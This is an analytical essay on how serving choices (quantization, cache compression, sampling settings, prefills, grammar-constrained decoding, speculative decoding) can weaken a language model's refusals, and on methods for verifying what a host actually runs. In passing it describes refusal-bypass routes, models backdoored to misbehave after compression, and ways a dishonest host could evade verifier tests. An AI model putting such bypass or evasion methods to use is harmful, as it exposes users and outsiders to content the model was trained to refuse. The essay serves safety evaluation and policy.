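Groq's tool calls were all valid, but it often made them at different points from Moonshot. Together mostly called tools at the right time, but got the format wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Moonshot accepts an F1 of 80% because its own service averaged only 84% when repeated runs were compared with each other. For a reasoning model tested at temperature 1.0, that average was 76% and the threshold was 73%, so a host that scored 72.2% on that model may have had little wrong with it. Chutes scored 68.1% and called tools 3,657 times, compared with 1,958 for Moonshot, which is harder to attribute to chance.

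vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a much worse first run, in which only 218 of more than 1,200 expected tool calls were valid. Most of the failures came from the chat template. For security reasons, vLLM passed a template only the options that the template declared, and Kimi's template hadn't declared the option that adds the marker for the start of the model's turn. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. vLLM also converted empty messages into a form that the template printed as stray code, and its parser discarded valid calls whose labels were slightly off. After Moonshot corrected the template, valid calls rose to 1,007.

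Most of the remaining errors came from the model calling tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's own service prevents this with constrained decoding, which vLLM did not yet apply here. So even a host that runs the weights correctly may lack a component that the developer's service depends on.

A missing turn marker could plausibly weaken refusals too, because safety training teaches a model how to reply in its own turn, and in some models the activations at that marker carry a clear signal of harm. The verifier wouldn't detect this because it measures tool use, not refusal.

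OpenRouter, the gateway, has also compared hosts. Clark (2025), in *Provider Variance*, says that the company has never believed a host lowered quality on purpose, and that differences shrink as hosts learn to run a new model. Oliva (2026), in *Auto Exacto*, attributes the differences mostly to the software that parses tool calls, and reports that quantization alone had no measurable effect on the quality of those calls. OpenRouter depends on good relations with its hosts, so it isn't a neutral judge of their motives, but its data cover billions of calls. These data don't settle whether a host's model is safe, because compressing a model's weights can make it refuse fewer harmful requests without lowering its quality scores.

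OpenRouter now re-ranks hosts about every five minutes and moves the worst performers to the back of the queue. Oliva reports that this cut errors in tool calls by 88% for one model, GLM-5. Because of the re-ranking, a caller who doesn't name a host can get a different stack from one request to the next.

In April 2026 Moonshot replaced its verifier with a broader one. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd benchmark scores users had reported came from wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's service therefore now requires temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95 when a model reasons. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* explains that the new verifier first sends a host disallowed values to check that the host rejects them. It then tests image reading, mathematics with long answers, tool use and programming. The mathematics test is partly meant to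 expose KV cache faults and quantization damage that short tests miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

Moonshot has also started working with hosts before releasing a model's weights. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* said it was settling technical details with hosts, and vLLM (2026) reported that approved partners were already testing their deployments. Moonshot also plans a public leaderboard of hosts. TrustList's *Moonshot to retire its Kimi K2 API models* reports that Moonshot intends to withdraw its Kimi K2 models from its own service at the end of December 2026. Hosts can keep running the weights, but testers will no longer have the original service to compare them with.

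None of the new tests covers refusal either. The nearest published work is *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested models on prompts about biological research. Using Anthropic's API predicted refusal far better than using any other provider, even after controlling for task type and risk. Nearly all of these refusals carried the same safety-policy code, so the study attributes them more to how callers reach the model than to the weights. But the providers served different models, so this can't show what happens when one model moves between hosts.

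Nobody seems to have published that comparison for commercial hosts, though it would take fairly little testing. A tester needs about 430 independent replies from each host to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 95% refusal rate from a 90% one at the 5% significance level.

### Why identical requests get different replies

If a tester checks a host by running the same request on a trusted copy of the model, the replies will usually differ even when the host is honest, because rounded sums depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

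An engine performs calculations in whichever order is fastest for its hardware, software and current load, so a caller's reply can depend on how busy the service is. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, other users' tokens can affect which sub-networks process the caller's tokens. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times on a large Qwen model with greedy decoding and got 80 different replies.

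The same lab showed that an engine can avoid much of this by adding numbers in the same order at every batch size. This makes the engine slower, because it can no longer use the fastest method for each load. With a fixed order, a verifier could require an exact match on one type of chip with one version of the software. But most hosts use several types of chip and their own modified engines, so a verifier has to decide how much difference to tolerate.

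### Comparing samples

A statistical test needs no cooperation from the host. It collects replies from the service and from a trusted copy, and asks whether both sets could come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

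Here $x$ and $x'$ are replies from the service, $y$ and $y'$ are replies from the trusted copy, and $k$ is the number of positions where two replies have the same token. If the two systems behave alike, replies match across systems as often as within them, and the result is zero. The tester shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recalculates to see how large a value chance can produce.

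The test can miss quantization. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), it detected quantized copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time and usually only about 5%, which is close to guessing if the false-alarm rate was the usual 5%. It also flagged a difference when the two sides used different serving software. That is a false alarm for a buyer who only wants to know whether the host is cheating, but someone relying on a safety test might still want to know, since a different engine may handle the template or the rounding differently.

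A dishonest host could recognise repeated test prompts and handle them properly, or substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reduces the first risk by asking for one reply to each prompt. The tester generates many replies locally, typically 100, and ranks the service's reply among them using a score from the trusted model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. Karvonen and colleagues note that this test couldn't reliably tell an 8-bit version of a model from the original.

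*One Token Is Enough* (2026) fingerprints each model from single-token replies, then uses the fingerprints on a live gateway to look for hosts that serve a different model from the one they advertise. Because the ideal fingerprint stays the same across hosts and temperatures, it is suitable for identifying a model but poorly suited to detecting that a host has changed the temperature.

### Recomputing part of the work

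A verifier who has the weights can do better by checking the host's tokens one at a time. Many engines sample by adding random noise to each logit and taking the highest total. The noise comes from the seed, so a verifier with the same seed can recreate it. Karvonen and colleagues call their version of this check Token-DiFR. It scores each token by

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

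where $\ell$ is a token's logit, $g$ its noise, $T$ the temperature, $\hat t$ the token that the verifier would have chosen and $t^*$ the one that the host returned. The score is zero when they agree. If the verifier's choice totals 7.31 and the host's 7.30, rounding is a likely explanation, but a gap of 3 suggests that something has changed.

The researchers tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and generated about a million tokens in each configuration. The verifier's token matched an honest host's more than 98% of the time. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished a 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect). Detecting an 8-bit KV cache took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because even a misconfigured host often returns more than 95% of the expected tokens. The method therefore works on batches of replies and usually can't show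 whether one particular reply is genuine.

Differences between honest hosts limited its sensitivity. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, running on several types of hardware, the standard score couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0. It also missed a simulated fault that ignored the probabilities for 1% of tokens and picked one of the top two at random. A score that gave more weight to rare large gaps detected both. One honest engine differed from the others by about as much as an 8-bit cache did, and the researchers left it out of their main baseline. They say users have to decide whether a difference of that size is acceptable.

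Token-DiFR requires no extra computation from the host. The verifier processes each finished reply in one pass, which is typically three to five times as efficient as generating it, and needs to check only a random sample of replies. But the host must disclose its sampling method and let callers set the seed. The researchers did not test speculative or constrained decoding, which many hosts use. Nobody outside the company that owns a closed model can apply the method to it.

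Sampling at temperature zero adds no random noise, so a caller can check a host serving an open-weight model without sharing a seed. But a dishonest host could run the correct model only for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest. Moonshot's rules for its reasoning models also require hosts to reject temperature zero, so callers can't use this check on hosts that follow them. Fixed sampling settings make hosts more consistent but also harder to verify unless they share seeds.

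A host that cooperates more fully can send a compressed record of the model's activations with each reply. The verifier computes its own record from the text and measures the distance between the two. This method, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and an 8-bit cache from about 20 tokens in the hardest case. On matching hardware, the record added less than half a byte per token.

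Activation records confirm only that the right model processed the text, not that it generated it. A host could write any reply, run the correct model over it and send a valid record. The method would therefore miss a changed temperature or a forced opening, both of which can weaken refusals. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining the method with the token check when the stakes are high.

A cryptographic proof could in principle let a verifier confirm that a computation was correct without repeating it. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token reply would take more than 18 days.

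All these methods test for departures from a reference, but a departure doesn't necessarily affect safety, as Kaya's 8-bit copies showed. So when a check fails, the tester still has to measure refusals on the host's stack.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can provide signed evidence of which software they loaded, a feature called attestation. The chip computes a hash of the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. A caller checks the signature and compares the hash with the one expected for an approved stack. The check doesn't sample model outputs, so ordinary rounding differences don't affect it. Changing a single byte of the hashed software gives a different hash. Attestation could also work for closed models, if someone the caller trusts has inspected the approved stack.

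The host needs suitable chips, and someone has to publish a new expected hash after each update. Callers who want to confirm that the hash belongs to particular source code need to be able to repeat the build exactly. Liu and Tsai's survey of model repositories suggests that this will be difficult.

Attestation also covers only what the hash includes. If sampling settings, system prompts or routing rules are supplied after the software has loaded, a host can change them without changing the hash. Software with a correct hash can also be faulty. Anthropic's servers would have passed attestation in August 2025 if the approved version had included the faulty token search.

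## Who controls each layer, and what a safety claim can cover

A caller may detect that a stack has changed, but only someone who controls the changed layer can fix it. Who controls that layer depends on whether the caller uses the developer's API, a cloud company that resells access, an independent host of open weights, or a copy on their own machine.

For each arrangement, the table shows who can change a layer and who can tell that it has changed. For a resold model, either the developer or the cloud company may run the servers, and "host" in that column means whichever one does. The entries for closed models are inferences from providers' documentation, and contracts may divide control differently.

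| Layer | Developer's own API | Cloud reseller | Third-party host of open weights | Self-hosted copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Change: developer; callers within its limits. See: developer; callers, if documented. | Change: host; callers within its limits. See: host; callers, if documented. | Change: host; callers within its limits. See: host; callers who have the weights and a shared seed. | Change and see: whoever runs the copy. |
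| Decoding constraints | Change: callers, if the developer accepts them. See: both. | Change: callers, if the host accepts them. See: both, but not the developer. | Change and see: whoever runs the copy. |
| Weights | Change: developer. See: developer. | Change: developer; host, if its contract allows. See: host. | Change: host, or whoever compressed the file. See: host; callers who compare many replies with a trusted copy. | Change: whoever runs or compressed the copy. See: whoever runs it, by testing it against the original. |
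| Cache | Change: developer. See: developer; callers may detect reuse, but not compression. | Change: host. See: host; callers may detect reuse, but not compression. | Change: host; other callers, if it shares a position-independent cache. See: host; callers may detect reuse, and compression if they have the weights. | Change and see: whoever runs the copy. |
| Speculation | Change: developer. See: developer; callers notice only speed. | Change: host. See: host; callers notice only speed. | Change: host. See: host; callers notice only speed. | Change and see: whoever runs the copy. |

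Callers of a closed model can learn very little about its weights, cache compression or speculative decoding, even when they pay for a different configuration. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that generates up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second at twice the usual price, and its release note doesn't explain how. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a Highspeed version of that model that is two to three times as fast. A caller who knows only the speed can't tell whether the host used faster chips, which should barely affect refusals, or relaxed speculative decoding, which can weaken them.

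A model's name doesn't identify the stack either. Fable 5.2 is available on six platforms, and Google Cloud alone has one version that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages. For this model, Amazon Bedrock still accepts an older computer-use tool that every other platform rejects. Anthropic documents that difference, but callers can't list the undocumented ones.

The developer of an open-weight model can't see how independent hosts run it, but the developer's published safety results may be the only ones the hosts' customers can find.

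### What the cases have in common

Several of these changes weaken refusals by altering the first few tokens of the reply. A high temperature makes an unusual opening more likely, a prefill supplies one, a grammar rules out the usual refusal, and a relaxed acceptance rule lets a weaker model determine the first words. Compressed weights and caches fit this explanation less well because they disturb the calculation at every token, and a compressed cache can also damage the model's record of the request before the reply begins. Safety training that extends beyond the first few tokens should therefore help more against prefills than against rounding errors from compression.

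Ordinary quality tests also missed much of the damage. Scores stayed good in some AWQ and GPTQ copies that refused less often, under relaxed speculative decoding, and in a shared cache that let one user choose another's answer. The most severe damage, such as at 2 bits, usually did lower quality scores. A bad quality score is therefore a good reason to reject a configuration, but a configuration with a good score still needs the refusal test.

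The cases differ in who intends harm and who suffers it. A caller who uses grammar-constrained decoding to obtain malware intends to hurt people outside the service. A host that compresses its cache intends no harm, but may expose its users to replies the developer trained the model not to give. Someone who uploads a model that misbehaves after compression harms both the host and its users, and someone who alters a shared cache harms other customers.

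These differences affect who is likely to pay for testing. Customers leave a host that gives them wrong answers or insecure code, so it has a commercial reason to look for these faults. It has less reason to look for replies that help a customer attack someone else, because that customer is satisfied, and the victim has no contract with the host and probably never learns which model the attacker used. Hosts therefore most need an obligation to test when the harm would fall on outsiders.

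### If anyone can remove the safety training

Someone who holds a model's weights can remove its safety training directly. In that case, attacks through the stack may add very little risk, and developers could better spend their effort elsewhere.

This is largely right for someone misusing a copy of a model on their own machine. Kaya concedes that prefill isn't a realistic attack on local weights for this reason, and used it only to measure how easily models stop refusing. The compliant openings in that study came from copies of the models with their refusals already removed. Someone determined to misuse a model has little need to adjust the temperature or the cache when a more thorough method like this is available.

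The objection doesn't apply to callers who can't edit the weights. Zhang and colleagues found that a programming-language grammar weakened refusals on services run by OpenAI and Fireworks AI, where the caller controls only the request. Some models on Fireworks have open weights, so a caller could in principle run an altered copy instead, but renting hardware for a 120-billion-parameter model takes more money and skill than adding a standard grammar to a request.

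A service can also put filters around the model. Zhang and colleagues designed their defence on the assumption that developers can't rely on filters, partly because filters slow down replies. That assumption is reasonable for testing what training alone can achieve, but a provider may well accept some delay on risky requests. The team's measurements on commercial services presumably include any filters those services then applied to API traffic, and the filters evidently didn't stop the attack.

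How much an attacker gains by getting past a closed model's refusals depends on how capable the freely available models are. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK AI Security Institute has estimated that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. By that estimate, open-weight models have probably caught up with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so its grammar weakness now gives attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. The same weakness in a current frontier model would give them access to capabilities several months ahead of open-weight models.

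Honest hosts face a separate risk that doesn't depend on what an attacker could do with the weights. A school that runs a 4-bit copy of a model doesn't want to remove the safety training, and may have chosen the model because of the developer's test results. If compression has weakened the model's refusals, the school's pupils bear the risk even though nobody attacked the model. Kaya concluded that the only way to find out whether this has happened is to compare the copy's refusals with the original's.

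The objection fails most clearly for models built to misbehave after compression, since there the person who holds the weights is the victim.

### What developers say they tested

Developers already name parts of the configuration they test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations with identical weights. Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser ones for approved organizations. Anthropic states which configuration it used for each evaluation and says it tested the final weights unless otherwise noted. A reader can therefore tell a result for the model from a result for the model with its safeguards.

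Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having more permissive safeguards and in another as having none. The difference may not matter for a test of the model's underlying abilities, but a reader who wants to know how often Mythos refuses needs to know which description applies.

The card also reports a result that depends on the stack. Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. When Anthropic tested the model on claude.ai, its own chat service, the safety instructions in the service's system prompt improved the results for both single requests and longer conversations. The weights were the same, so a company that builds on the API with its own system prompt may not get the better results.

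Some developers test conditions that their customers can't reproduce. In its June 2026 system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model was slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6 at resisting prefills and harmful system prompts. Outside researchers can no longer measure resistance to prefills through Anthropic's API, so publishing the result sets a good precedent for other developers.

Capability scores often come with more detail about settings. Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the Fable 5 system card reports that most coding scores were averaged over five trials at maximum effort with default sampling. On FrontierCode Diamond, a set of hard programming tasks, the score rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot also ran its model at maximum effort, mostly inside Anthropic's Claude Code tool. The same weights could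 score much lower with less reasoning effort or in a different tool.

How a developer combines repeated trials matters as much as the settings. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 30% of the time will average about 30% over five trials but has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The higher figure is closer to what an attacker gets, if they can recognise a success and discard the failures.

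These disclosures mostly concern things a caller can notice or choose, such as the system prompt, the safeguards and the effort level. They omit the precision of the tested weights, whether the engine compressed the cache, and whether it used speculative decoding. Naming the tested combination would take almost no effort, even though testing every combination would be impractical.

### What regulators and government testers ask for

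The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on companies whose general-purpose models are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code, which its lead drafters assumed would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

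The chapter applies to models rather than to the systems built from them. But its signatories recognise that an assessment should include, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system's architecture, the surrounding software and the computing power available at inference, because these can change how well safeguards work. Experiments on inference stacks have found the same.

Signatories also agree to draw out a model's abilities as fully as current methods allow, which evaluators call elicitation. Their methods must at least match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model. They must also match how the signatory expects the model to be used, for example by giving it the same tools. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reports with these requirements. It notes that some developers report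 varying the computing power available in tests of hacking and weapons knowledge, and that some reported results count a success if any of five attempts succeeds.

The rules on evaluations don't mention quantization, caching or decoding. They arguably still cover compressed copies of an open-weight model, because its developer can easily foresee that many people will run it at 4 bits. But a developer could read the rules more narrowly, because the chapter's examples of different model versions include changes to fine-tuning, tools or safeguards but not to numerical precision. Regulators could remove the doubt by adding numerical precision and serving engine to the examples.

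Other provisions would suit claims about a stack well. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies why the risks are acceptable and states the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report resembles what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. "We tested full-precision weights with an uncompressed cache" would be a natural condition to include.

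A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something, such as an increase in the computing power available to the model, has seriously undermined the justification. If it is deliberately changing the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The duty to reassess may never arise for changes that look harmless. For example, an engineer who compresses a cache to save memory has no reason to think that refusals have changed until somebody tests them. A fixed list of stack changes that always require a short refusal test would avoid this problem.

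The chapter may also help outside testers regain some of the control they lost when Anthropic removed settings from its public API. Evaluation teams should have adequate access to the model, which can include its activations, its raw token scores and a version with the fewest safeguards. With token scores, a tester can estimate the chance of a harmful opening directly instead of drawing hundreds of samples. However, only evaluators whom the developer accepts get this access.

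Hosts have far fewer duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's obligations only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Compressing a model takes minutes or hours on a few processors, which is far below this threshold. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, describes the threshold as a rule of thumb and says the main test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. On that reading, a host whose compressed copy had stopped refusing dangerous requests might take on a provider's obligations, however little computing power the compression used. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

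In practice, the developer has to anticipate what hosts will do. The Commission says that developers must give the companies that build on their models technical documentation, including instructions for use and infrastructure needs. Developers of free and open-source models can be exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A developer could use this documentation to list the precisions and engines it has tested for refusals, which would make it easier to hold a host to account for choosing something else.

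Government testers also face the question of what their results cover. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes a joint test by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The testers gave Kimi K3 initial access to a deliberately vulnerable imitation of a corporate network, and it completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts.

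Interpreting this result requires knowing the number of attempts and the starting access. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%, at 95% confidence. Other companies can now run Kimi K3 on their own servers, with precision, effort settings and tools that may differ from those in the test. Their copies might do worse if poorly configured or better if well equipped.

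### Removing the ability instead of the willingness

Refusal training teaches a model not to do harm but leaves it able to. A developer can instead try to keep dangerous abilities out of the weights, so that changes to the inference stack can expose less harmful behavior. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026.

According to Maier, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities as training progressed, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general data used midway through training and in the tasks used for reinforcement learning. For the release, it removed the security material from both and kept the general programming tasks.

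Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained with the security material left in. The test used recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software such as the Linux kernel, with its usual protections on. Each model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of tasks within three attempts, and the released model on 81.0%.

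Developers rarely publish such a direct comparison. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%, which suggests that removing the data had a real effect. But the released model is still very good at this work, completing 81.0% of the tasks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives its predecessor's score as 33%, so removing the data eliminated only about a sixth of the new model's gain.

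An attacker might recover some of the difference by making more attempts. If every task had the same chance of success on every attempt, the released model would solve about 89% of tasks within four attempts and 94% within five. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the remaining failures are probably concentrated in the hardest ones, so progress would be slower. Still, a nine-point reduction measured at three attempts is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with many more.

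Removing dangerous knowledge from the weights works regardless of who runs the model. No temperature, prefill, grammar or cache format can bring out knowledge that the weights don't contain, and disabling the model's refusals doesn't restore it either. Removal is especially attractive for open weights because the developer can't recall them. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute warns that open models with growing hacking abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

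Removal protects only against the kind of harm the model would have learned from the missing material, so K3.1 Pro's refusals in other areas are as exposed to stack changes as before. Someone with the weights could also try to train the missing skills back in, or use another model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that other Chinese developers are deliberately improving their open-weight models' performance on cybersecurity tasks. One of them, Z.ai, gave only selected security partners access to its strong GLM-5.3 model, which controls who can use a skill without removing it.

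Defenders lose something too, because the skills needed to attack software also help repair it. Moonshot argues that open models help people audit old code that rarely gets a security review, and that it only wants to avoid exceeding what available models can already do. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had already been public for at least three months. That is a sensible standard for judging added risk, but the evidence that K3.1 Pro meets it comes from Moonshot's own benchmark. Outsiders can test the released weights, but they can't repeat the main comparison without the version that Moonshot kept.

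### A claim that names its stack

In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" (a jailbreak is a way of getting past the model's safeguards). Anthropic is properly cautious here, since it reports the result of a search and doesn't promise that no jailbreak exists. But the sentence doesn't specify where Anthropic searched or which later changes would require another search.

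The version below adds that information. The date, the safeguards and the API's restrictions are real. The platform tested, the effort level, the number of repetitions, the untested platforms and the promise to retest are invented for illustration.

As of 1 September 2026, testers had found no critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's own API. They tested it with its safeguards on, at default sampling settings and high effort, and sent each harmful request 100 times. The API did not accept prefills or forced tool use. The testers did not test the versions that Amazon and Google run. Anthropic will repeat the tests before it changes the precision of the weights or the cache, or the rule for accepting a draft model's tokens.
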